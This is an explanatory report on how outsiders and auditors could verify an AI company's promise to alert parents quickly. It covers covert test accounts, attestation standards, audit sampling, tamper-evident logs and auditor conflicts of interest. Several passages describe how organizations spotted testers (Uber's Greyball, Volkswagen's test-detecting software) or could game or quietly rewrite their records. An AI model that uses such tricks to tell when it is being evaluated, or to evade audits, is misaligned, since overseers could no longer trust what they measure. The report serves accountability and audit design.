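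| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 64% |

The share more than doubled in the first two years, which suggests that regular public testing can push companies to respond faster. A 2017 German law, which set fines of up to €50 million for platforms that handled complaints about illegal content badly, may also have contributed. If the Commission had tested only in 2020, it would have gotten a very flattering impression of the companies and missed the decline that followed.

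These figures also have weaknesses. The groups chose which posts to report, so the sample wasn't random, and the participating groups and platforms changed over the years. Some groups sent notices through channels reserved for trusted organizations, where the company could see who was reporting.

The revised code of January 2025 relies more openly on known testers, a network of nonprofit and public bodies called monitoring reporters. The companies commit to reviewing at least half of these reporters' notices within 24 hours and are supposed to make their best efforts to reach two-thirds. That minimum is lower than the share reviewed in time in every earlier round except the first. A company could meet it by handling these organizations' notices quickly and letting everybody else wait. Tests by groups that report as ordinary users, as digiQ did, can help detect this.

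Notices are easier to test than parental alerts because the tester decides when to send one, knows the company has received it, and can see whether the post disappears. With an alert, the tester doesn't know whether anyone at the company had a case to review.

### Secret shoppers in American medicine

American researchers have long phoned doctors' offices while pretending to be patients. In *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (2011), Bisgaier and Rhodes had callers pose as mothers who needed a specialist's appointment for a child. They called 273 Chicago-area clinics twice, about a month apart, with the same story, except that the child had private insurance in one call and public insurance for low-income families in the other. The clinics turned away 11% of the privately insured children and 66% of the publicly insured children. At clinics that accepted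 both, the publicly insured child would have waited 22 days longer on average.

Only the insurance changed between the two calls, so it's hard to attribute the difference to anything else. Pairs like these would have made the Youth AI Safety Institute's comparison of old and new accounts much stronger. The institute could have sent the same script at about the same time to two accounts, one with weeks of sensitive history and one without.

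Secret shoppers can also check a company's published information. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health providers listed in the directories of 12 private Medicare plans. They could get an appointment only 18% of the time, often because a number didn't work or the provider wasn't taking new patients.

Regulators have since made this kind of test part of enforcement. Under a 2024 federal rule, states are due to have independent bodies run secret-shopper surveys of private Medicaid plans every year, starting in 2028. In at least 90% of cases, patients must be able to get an appointment within a fixed limit, such as ten business days for outpatient mental health care, and the surveys measure whether they can.

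### Testing safety features one by one

In 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 either did not work as described or were difficult to use, Engadget reports. A working feature buried under several menus also counted toward the 51, so the number of broken features may be lower. The result suggests that parents should be cautious about any company's list of protections.

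The same distinction matters for ChatGPT's alerts. If a parent never links an account because the process is confusing, the family gets no alert, even if the classifier and reviewers are excellent. A tester who links every account successfully will miss that problem. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who took the launch announcement at face value would hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". To judge that broader impression, testers need to cover the whole process, starting with a parent who has just heard about the feature.

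### When a company recognizes the testers

Covert tests stop working when the company can identify the testers. In 2014, code inspectors in Portland, Oregon, posed as passengers to catch Uber drivers who were working without permission. Uber identified some of the inspectors and showed them a version of its app with imaginary cars, or had drivers cancel on them. The New York Times revealed the program, called Greyball, in 2017. According to its report, Uber looked for people who often opened the app near government offices and checked whether their credit cards had links to the police or city authorities. Uber also noted the numbers of the cheap phones on sale in local shops, because inspectors were buying them to open new accounts.

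Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar without human involvement. Their software detected official emissions tests, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving.

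There's no evidence that OpenAI has tried to recognize Common Sense Media's accounts, but it might do so by accident. A real 13-year-old is unlikely to work through 13 mental health conditions in a few weeks, and OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider a user's behavior over time. An attentive reviewer could reasonably conclude that the account belonged to a researcher and dismiss its flags. The missing alerts would then be a sign of careful review, and reviewers might have treated a real child quite differently. The new accounts were also odd, since each went from its first message to a disclosure of danger within minutes.

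A company that wanted to look good could do the opposite and send suspected testers to its best reviewers. Either way, the results would not reliably show what happens to ordinary families.

### A better test

Testers could avoid many of these problems by starting earlier. They could open accounts several months ahead and use them as a teenager would, for homework, games and gossip, on different devices and in different places. They should link each account to a parent weeks before the test, which would also avoid OpenAI's three-hour delay. One parent can link to several teenagers on ChatGPT, but each teenager should have a separate one, or a single suspicious account could expose all the others.

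Testers should choose the time of each test at random, including nights, weekends and holidays. Otherwise they'll probably test during office hours, when a company is most likely to have enough reviewers. If they work in California, as Common Sense Media's testers did, they should also recruit people elsewhere who can write naturally in other languages.

Some of the accounts should serve as controls. One group could have ordinary conversations, to show how often parents get alerts for no reason. Another could discuss something that sounds dangerous out of context, such as a school play about suicide, where anyone who read the whole conversation would see that the teenager was safe. Testers couldn't see the reviewers, but if parents received alerts about the play as often as about real danger, it would be hard to believe that someone was reading carefully.

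The testers also need to check that messages can reach the parent. OpenAI notifies a parent when a teenager unlinks an account, so if a test produces no alert, the tester could unlink the teenager's account and see whether that notice arrives. If it does, a wrong address or a full inbox probably didn't cause the missing alert.

Before the first session, the testers should give an independent third party, such as a university, a list of when they linked each account, when they planned to use it, what they would write and what result they expected. Each test would have its own code, such as an unusual phrase in the conversation. The testers then couldn't quietly leave out unfavorable results, and the company couldn't later dispute how long the accounts had been linked. Such a list would have settled much of the dispute between OpenAI and the institute.

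After the last session, the third party could give the codes to the company and ask it to look up each case. For each missing alert, the company would say whether its classifier had raised a flag, when someone opened it and what that person decided. The company could still give false answers, but it would risk being caught, because it wouldn't know everything the testers had recorded.

### Reviewers, police and terms of service

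Every successful test leads a reviewer to believe a child is in danger and takes up time they could spend helping a real child. At 15 minutes each, 300 tests would need 75 hours of review. Spread over a month, that's ten cases a day, which a team with 20,000 daily flags would hardly notice. But a single test could still delay help for a teenager who writes in Dutch, if it occupies the only Dutch-speaking reviewer on duty just before the teenager's message arrives. Testers can reduce this risk by ending a session as soon as an alert arrives and by running no more tests than they need.

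Doctors raised a similar objection to secret shoppers in 2011, when the US health department planned to have callers pose as patients at more than 4,000 doctors' offices. The department dropped the plan within days of it becoming public because doctors were so angry. The argument for testing parental alerts is stronger, since the company publishes no results and families have no other way to find out whether the system works.

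Police referrals are a more serious danger. The woman in Florida who threatened a sheriff's office in her chats with Claude was arrested, and a tester who wrote something similar might be too. Responding to a test could also keep officers from a real emergency. One of BrightCanary's tests included threats to other people, which is hard to justify without an arrangement with the company being tested. Tests about self-harm are safer, but OpenAI has considered calling emergency services when it can't reach a parent, so whoever plays the parent needs to answer the phone.

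Before contacting the police, the company could ask the third party whether the account was on the list of test accounts. The third party would answer only after the reviewer had recorded a decision. The testers would then learn what the reviewer had decided, and the police would not be called about an invented teenager. The third party would need someone available at all hours.

A tester who registers as a 13-year-old also breaks OpenAI's terms of use, which require users to give accurate information when they open an account. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that researchers who opened fake accounts on job sites to look for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main US computer-fraud law just by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Uber at first defended Greyball as a way to refuse rides to people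 who violated its terms, including people who helped officials with undercover stings.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their products in good faith and follow agreed rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI for access to test its products before and after release. An agreement would have to let the testers choose their accounts and dates in secret. For example, OpenAI could consent to 300 tests over the coming year and learn which conversations were tests only after the year ended.

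## How would an audit of the company's own records work?

An auditor with access to the company's records could find out why an alert never arrived, which an outside tester can't. Accountants already check companies' non-financial claims, such as those about carbon emissions, and have detailed standards for this work.

### What an attestation is

In an attestation, a company makes a written statement, and an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, signs an opinion on whether the statement meets specified criteria. The main international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accountants use in many countries.

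For the promise to parents, OpenAI would measure its own response times and sign a statement such as "From January to June 2027, we decided 96% of cases within an hour." The criteria would be the rules for calculating that figure, including which cases count and when timing starts. The practitioner would gather evidence from logs, work schedules and interviews, and then give an opinion on whether the 96% is right.

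Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people who rely on the opinion must be able to see them. If the criteria don't meet these requirements, the practitioner normally has to decline the job. OpenAI's statement that it "strives" to review cases within an hour would probably fail because it describes only an aim. The practitioner would first have to ask the company for a firmer statement.

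The standard counts omissions as misstatements. If a company left 4,000 unopened flags out of its figures, its statement could be wrong even though every number in it was accurate. The practitioner also has to consider how large an error must be to matter to readers. A company that reported 96% when the true figure was 88% would mislead a parent, while an error of 0.1 percentage points wouldn't.

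A practitioner can also do the measuring, which ISAE 3000 calls a direct engagement. US standards have the same option, and MNCPA, an association of accountants in Minnesota, says the biggest difference between the two kinds of examination is who does the measuring. A direct engagement might suit OpenAI's promise, since the company has published no response times to attest to.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

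ISAE 3000 has two assurance levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company calculated the 96% figure correctly in all important respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figure was wrong.

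Limited and reasonable assurance can involve very different work, though they sound similar in a press release. With limited assurance, the practitioner has to consider how the company prepared its figures and look for errors where they seem likely. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner also has to examine the company's controls over the figures, such as who can edit a decision time, and must do more than ask the staff responsible. A practitioner who relies on those controls has to test whether they work.

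In the United States, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. Accountants also offer "agreed-upon procedures", in which they carry out a list of steps and report what they found without giving an opinion. This isn't assurance under ISAE 3000. A company could pick 25 cases, hire an accountant to check them, and then announce that independent accountants had found no late reviews. Readers should therefore check the type of engagement before the result.

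### What SOC 2 reports cover

AI companies already publicize one kind of attestation, the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the controls a company uses to run its systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) distinguishes two types of report.

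A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, not whether they worked. *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assesses the design of METR's security controls as of a single day, August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls worked over a period, often several months or a year. For the promise to parents, a Type 1 report might confirm that on June 30 the company had reviewers scheduled around the clock and an alarm for any flag that had waited 45 minutes. Only a Type 2 report would involve testing whether the alarm went off and whether anybody responded.

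A Type 2 report contains the company's description of its system, management's written assertion, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Readers can see from the tests and results how many cases the auditor checked and which ones failed.

A company can choose which of five categories its SOC 2 report covers. The most relevant is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system does its work completely, accurately and on time. The AICPA's definition mentions delay and omission. The criteria allow for commitments that a company makes in public statements, so in principle an auditor could examine a promise to alert parents within an hour. But the auditor's opinion would be about the company's controls, and wouldn't necessarily give the share of alerts that were late.

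OpenAI's SOC 2 report doesn't seem to cover the promise. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025, to June 30, 2026, but not processing integrity. Availability is about whether people can access and use a system, and the AICPA's criteria set no minimum performance level for it.

Existing audits may also leave out consumer products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists the business and education versions of ChatGPT, the service for software developers, and the coding assistant Codex, among others. It doesn't list the consumer version, the one a teenager would use at home. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports under its commercial products and deals with its consumer products on a separate page.

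OpenAI gives the full report only to customers and other users who log in to its portal, so it may contain something relevant that the public description leaves out. But nothing public suggests that either company's SOC 2 report covers review times, and a SOC 2 badge doesn't give parents evidence that alerts arrive.

The AICPA also has a public version, SOC 3, which contains the opinion but not the detailed tests. A company that wants to reassure parents would do better to publish both the opinion and the tests, because the late cases would appear in the test results.

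### Auditing the one-hour claim

Suppose a company states that, in at least 95% of cases on linked teenage accounts, it made a decision and sent any notification within 60 minutes of the prompt. The figures below are invented, but an auditor could follow the same steps at a real company.

The auditor starts with the definitions, including any changes during the period. OpenAI started alerting parents to account bans over violence in July 2026, and in August it announced alerts about eating disorders. An audit of that year should report each category separately, because in a combined figure, a good result for self-harm could hide slow reviews of a newer category.

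The auditor next needs the population, meaning the full list of flags to be checked. This list should come from the classifier's raw output, not from the review queue, since a flag that got lost on the way to the queue would be missing from it. Ideally, the auditor runs the search or watches an engineer run it, and keeps a copy of the result. OpenAI also uses blocklists and other detection tools, so the auditor would need the output of every system that can send a case to reviewers.

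The auditor then reconciles the raw output with the queue, which means accounting for every difference between them.

| | Flags |
|---|---|
| Raised by the classifier | 46,000 |
| Repeat flags merged under the company's stated rule | −5,200 |
| The company's own test accounts | −300 |
| Accounts linked for less than three hours | −500 |
| **Population** | **40,000** |
| Found in the review queue | 39,880 |
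| Missing from the queue | 120 |

The company has to explain the 120 missing flags. Perhaps a software fault deleted them one Sunday. Whatever the cause, nobody reviewed them, so they count as late. The auditor should also check some of the exclusions, because 300 flags from "test accounts" might include some from real teenagers.

Some records from outside the review system can help with this step. OpenAI says that with Trusted Contact, its alert feature for adults, ChatGPT tells users when it flags their conversation for human review, and that no conversation goes to a reviewer without this notice. The number of notices should therefore match the number of cases that entered the queue. For alerts to parents, the services that deliver the company's emails and text messages may have their own records of what it sent. If outside testers have given a third party a list of their conversations,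 the auditor can also look for each of those in the raw output.

Once the company has handed over the full list, the auditor draws a random sample of 300 flags and asks for their records the same day. If the company knew the sample in advance, it could tidy up only those 300 records.

The auditor traces each case through the company's systems. The chat server should record when the prompt was sent, the classifier should record when it flagged the prompt, the review tool should record when someone opened the case and when they decided it, and the email service should record when the alert was sent. These times should be in a sensible order, and the systems' clocks should agree. If the review tool's clock is four minutes behind the others, a decision that took 63 minutes will appear to have taken 59. The auditor should also check whether anyone changed the recorded times afterward.

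The auditor should also use software to calculate the response time for all 40,000 flags, which would take seconds. But the results will be accurate only if the recorded times are. The auditor can check those times by tracing a sample of flags by hand.

The auditor also needs to watch reviewers at work, including on a Saturday night. The auditor can ask a reviewer to handle a case from start to finish, and note which parts of the conversation appear on the screen and which click records the decision time. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so the auditor should compare the time spent per case on the observed shift with the records from other nights.

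Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to ask the company whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged deliberate misstatement. The auditor should also ask reviewers, because managers may not know or may not want to say. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, schedulers told inspectors about the wrong dates.

Finally, the auditor lists the exceptions, which are the cases that missed the limit or have a faulty record. In this example there are three:

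- One flag never reached the queue.
- One waited three hours on a Saturday night.
- A reviewer decided one after 52 minutes, but the company sent the alert 20 minutes later.

The auditor must count all of these cases, even if the company argues that each was a one-off with an unusual cause, because each case in a random sample of 300 from 40,000 represents about 133 in the full set.

### What three late cases out of 300 mean

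Three late cases in a sample of 300 is 1%, which suggests that about 400 of the 40,000 flags were late. A different random sample might have contained one late case or six, so the auditor should also give a margin of error. A standard method for small counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 80 to 1,160 late flags. The auditor already knows of 120 late flags from the reconciliation, so the true number must be at least that high.

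This result supports the company's claim that at least 95% of cases were on time, because the top of the interval for the late rate is well below 5%. It wouldn't support a claim of 99%, because the true figure could easily be 98%, even though the estimate is exactly 99%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise. If 12 of 1,200 flags were late, the estimated late rate would still be 1%, but the interval would shrink to about 0.5% to 1.7%.

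An overall figure can also hide periods of slow review. Suppose 4,000 of the flags arrived on weekend nights. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of those. If all three late cases were among them, the estimated late rate for weekend nights would be 10%, with an interval from 2% to 27%, which is too wide to be much use. The auditor could fix this by drawing a separate, larger sample from weekend nights and weighting the results when combining them into an overall figure.

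The auditor has to draw the sample from the full list of flags. Suppose there were 40,000 flags, and reviewers closed 36,000 of them, 1% late, and never opened the other 4,000. Counting the 360 late reviews and the 4,000 unopened flags, 10.9% of all cases are late. A random sample of 300 from the full list would contain about 33 late cases, but a sample of the same size from the closed reviews would contain about three, and the auditor would report 1%.

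Even if the auditor checked all 36,000 closed reviews, they wouldn't find any unopened flags. Sampling only closed reviews is an easy mistake to make, because the company's reviewing software may well list completed cases but not forgotten ones.

### Making records hard to rewrite

An auditor who arrives in July to check January's reviews has to trust that nobody has changed the records since. The company can make such changes detectable with a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same digest.

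In a hash chain, each new log entry includes the digest of the entry before it. If someone changes a decision time in the 500th entry, that entry's digest changes too and no longer matches the copy in the 501st. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the 501st entry, then the 502nd, and so on to the end of the log.

A company that controls the whole log could change an old entry and rebuild the rest of the chain to match, because a computer can do this quickly. The company therefore needs to give the latest digest to an outsider, such as a university, at regular intervals. If it later changes an old entry, its log will no longer match the university's digest. The university learns nothing about the conversations, since nobody can work back from the digest to the log.

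The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking digests in this way in 1991. Their company, Surety, later printed a digest every week in the classified section of The New York Times. To falsify an old record without being detected, someone would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

The company can also get a trusted timestamp for a record. It sends a digest of the record to an independent service, which adds the current time and digitally signs both. The signature proves that the record existed by that time.

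A daily digest isn't enough to check a promise measured in minutes. If the company lodges its digest at midnight, someone could change a decision time from 63 minutes to 59 before then, and the digest would include the false time. The company could instead lodge a digest every few minutes, or get a trusted timestamp for each decision as the reviewer makes it. Both take few resources, because the outsider only has to store a short string of characters.

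The company also has to be able to delete conversations when users ask. It can do so without breaking the chain if the log contains only times, decisions and random case numbers, and the conversations are stored separately.

### The precedent of website certificates

Website security provides a precedent for checking deadlines with public records. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser confirms the site is genuine by checking a digital certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority gives a certificate to a fraudster, or a thief steals a site's secret key, the authority has to revoke the certificate before criminals can use it to impersonate the site.

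The industry's rules require an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key, and within five days for many other faults. Broadly, both periods start when the authority learns of the problem.

For years, outsiders had no good way to know which certificates existed. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed public logs of certificates, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to be in them. The logs use a branching version of the hash chain, so outsiders can check that nobody has removed an entry. Authorities also publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked. A researcher who finds a faulty certificate can report it and check whether the authority meets the deadline.

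In 2024 Entrust, a large American certificate authority, was slow to revoke thousands of certificates that broke the industry's rules, arguing that replacing them quickly would disrupt its customers. That June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later in the year, citing a pattern of failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla soon made a similar decision for its Firefox browser.

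An AI company can't copy all of this. Certificates are public by nature, but nobody should publish a list of teenagers who may be suicidal. Outsiders can find a faulty certificate on their own, but they can't see which conversations should have led to a flag. Browser makers could punish Entrust directly by no longer accepting its certificates, and no one has that power over a chatbot's alerts. An AI company could still publish its digests and the daily number of flags, decisions and open cases. An auditor could later check those totals against the sealed log, and the company could no longer revise them quietly.

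### What a sealed log can't prove

A sealed log proves that nobody has changed an entry since the company sealed it, but not that the entry was true. If a reviewer closes a case without reading it, the log will still show that the case was reviewed.

An intact chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the software never writes a flag to the log, the chain will still look intact because no entry has been altered. The auditor still has to reconcile the log with the classifier's raw output, and should look for outside testers' conversations in both.

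Timestamps are also better evidence of when a review ended than of when the hour began. A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, so it can prove that a reviewer had made a decision by 9:58 p.m., but not that a flag was new when the company recorded it. To look faster, a company could wait 40 minutes before logging each flag, which would then get a genuine timestamp that was 40 minutes late. To establish when the hour began, the auditor needs the time of the prompt. A covert tester has an independent record of that, and a teenager's own chat history might provide another.

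Sealed logs would have done little to catch some of the worst cases in other fields. They would have shown that ambulance staff changed response times after they were recorded, but not that hospital schedulers entered a false date from the start.

### Who gets to read the conversations?

An auditor can check response times without reading any conversations. The auditor needs only a list of random case numbers with the times, the type of flag, the decision, and whether a person or software made it. This metadata might still identify someone, such as a 14-year-old in a small town whose account was flagged at 3 a.m., but the auditor can work with it on the company's premises and publish only totals.

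Checking whether reviewers made good decisions also requires someone to read what the teenager wrote. In the example, the auditor might choose 100 of the 300 sampled cases, 50 that led to an alert and 50 that reviewers dismissed. Two clinicians would read each case without knowing what the reviewer had decided. This would give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers were wrong, but it would reveal a team that dismissed nearly everything.

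Accountants aren't qualified to make these judgments. ISAE 3000 allows them to use outside experts, but they have to assess the experts' competence and objectivity, and they remain responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) amended the standard's rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so the new rules would probably apply to an audit of OpenAI's first Community Safety Report.

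*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several ways to protect sensitive material during an audit. Auditors could work at the company's offices, on monitored devices, or in a "clean room", a separate environment where people can analyze data with less risk of leaks. Different auditors could see different parts of the material, so that no one has all of it. Auditors would also sign confidentiality agreements and could face legal claims or professional sanctions for breaking them.

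Technology might reduce how much people have to read. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, software can analyze data without either side getting a copy of the other's private material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with a tool from the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that weren't in public use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarize material that is too sensitive to share. Using such a summary to judge a review would be risky, because it might leave out the message that the reviewer had missed.

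These proposals mainly protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information. A teenager's conversation needs further protection. The company should remove names, addresses and schools before the clinicians see it, and the clinicians shouldn't be able to make copies. They also need a quick way to tell the company if they find a child who may still be in danger. An audit months later will usually be too late to help, which is a reason to do some of the reading soon after the reviews.

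Reading conversations that the classifier didn't flag would be much harder to justify. If OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is right, an auditor who read a week's conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen users would find about 15 such people, after invading the privacy of nearly 10,000 others. Invented conversations from test accounts are a better way to find out what the classifier misses, even though they may be less realistic.

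### How deep should an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine leading AI companies' safety and security claims with access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Steven Adler, who analyzed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, is one of many co-authors. Their proposal covers far more than alerts, including the theft of AI models and the use of AI models in cyberattacks. It also lists the facilitation of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine, so the promise to parents would fall within its scope.

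Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The lowest corresponds roughly to limited assurance and the second to reasonable assurance. The cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are for much broader audits of a company's AI systems. The third column applies each level to the one-hour claim.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could examine | What could still go wrong |
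|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Written policies, company statements and a few key staff | Staff may not follow the policies |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records and interviews with several teams | Problems outside the samples, or deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Any record, with continuous monitoring of the queue | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
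| AAL-4 | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a policy of alerting parents within an hour, but would have to take the company's word for much of what happens in practice. That's too weak for this claim, because a written policy doesn't help a parent if too few reviewers are on duty. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could carry out most of the audit described above.

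Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might be ready during 2027 if companies and others soon invested heavily in them.

Those dates are for audits of whole companies. To verify everything an AI company does, an auditor would have to be sure of finding every model and hidden training run, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem". For the promise to parents, the auditor needs only a complete list of flags from a known set of detection tools, so an audit of this one claim should be possible sooner and for less money. Tamper-evident logs are also easier to set up for one claim. Brundage and colleagues reserve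 them for AAL-4, where they would cover a company's entire infrastructure, but a company could seal a single log of flags and decisions today with methods from the 1990s.

However, a narrow audit risks what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor could correctly find that OpenAI reviewed 97% of teenagers' cases within an hour while flags on adults' accounts went unread for days. The audit report should therefore include the number and age of open cases in the other queues, even if the auditor gives no opinion on them.

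An audit result can also go out of date quickly. If the company changed the classifier a week after the audit and it raised twice as many flags, the same reviewers might no longer keep up. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes significantly. For the promise to parents, those conditions could include the version of the classifier, the types of danger it covers and the number of reviewers on each shift. Under this rule, a certificate from June 2026 would have needed reassessing in July, when OpenAI added alerts about violence, and again once the alerts about eating disorders it announced in August were working.

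If a company refuses to provide some of these records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. ISAE 3000 normally requires practitioners to decline an engagement if the company restricts the work so much beforehand that they expect to be unable to reach a conclusion. A practitioner could reasonably decline on that basis if an AI company offered its list of closed reviews but not the classifier's raw output.

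## Can an auditor paid by the company be relied on?

In most kinds of auditing, the company being audited chooses the auditors, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. An auditor who turns down the work loses the fee, and the company can look for someone less demanding. An auditor who reports that 12% of alerts were late may lose the client. The parents who would benefit from that finding have no say in choosing the auditor.

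### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke on three visits, then reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings.

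Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
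- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

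Near the end, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, like the ambulance times that bunched just under eight minutes. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, since the usual fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

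Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an accurate report posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants.

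Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some separate evidence for that part, but the researchers did not randomize that step.

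The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Would a large accounting firm behave differently?

Gujarat's auditors competed on price, and their clients mostly wanted a cheap report that would pass. A global accounting firm has much more to lose, because it could lose other clients over one false opinion. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large firms, but say American experience shows that these incentives aren't always enough. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron,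 which was paying it about $52 million a year. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came to light, but the risk of this hadn't prevented the bad audit.

A large firm probably wouldn't invent readings for OpenAI's response times. It's more likely to make lenient choices that it can defend. It might accept that the hour starts when a flag reaches the review queue, or describe a serious backlog as an area for improvement. Remeasurements like Gujarat's wouldn't catch a lenient start time, because a second auditor who used the same definition would get the same answer. Readers could catch it if the company published its definitions.

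How much the auditor depends on the client for income also matters. A global accounting firm can afford to lose the fee for one chatbot audit, although it may want to sell the same company tax advice or consulting. A specialist AI auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income if one of them left.

### Yearly audits under EU law

The closest existing example is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including those on handling reports of illegal content. According to EU Reporter, the Commission's detailed rules set out how companies should verify their auditor's competence and independence, so the audited company is the first to judge whether its auditor is independent.

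*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. The social network X hired FTI Consulting instead.

The second round of Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results, though KPMG conducts some of these audits and so has an interest in how they look. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. Opinions on individual duties were much better: 79% were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. Four of the five duties closest to human review and response times had worse results than average.

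| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to challenge the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Process those reports promptly and carefully | 38% | 29% | 14% | 19% |
| Tell users promptly what happened to their complaint | 57% | 19% | 24% | 0% |
| Give priority to reports from officially trusted organizations | 62% | 14% | 24% | 0% |
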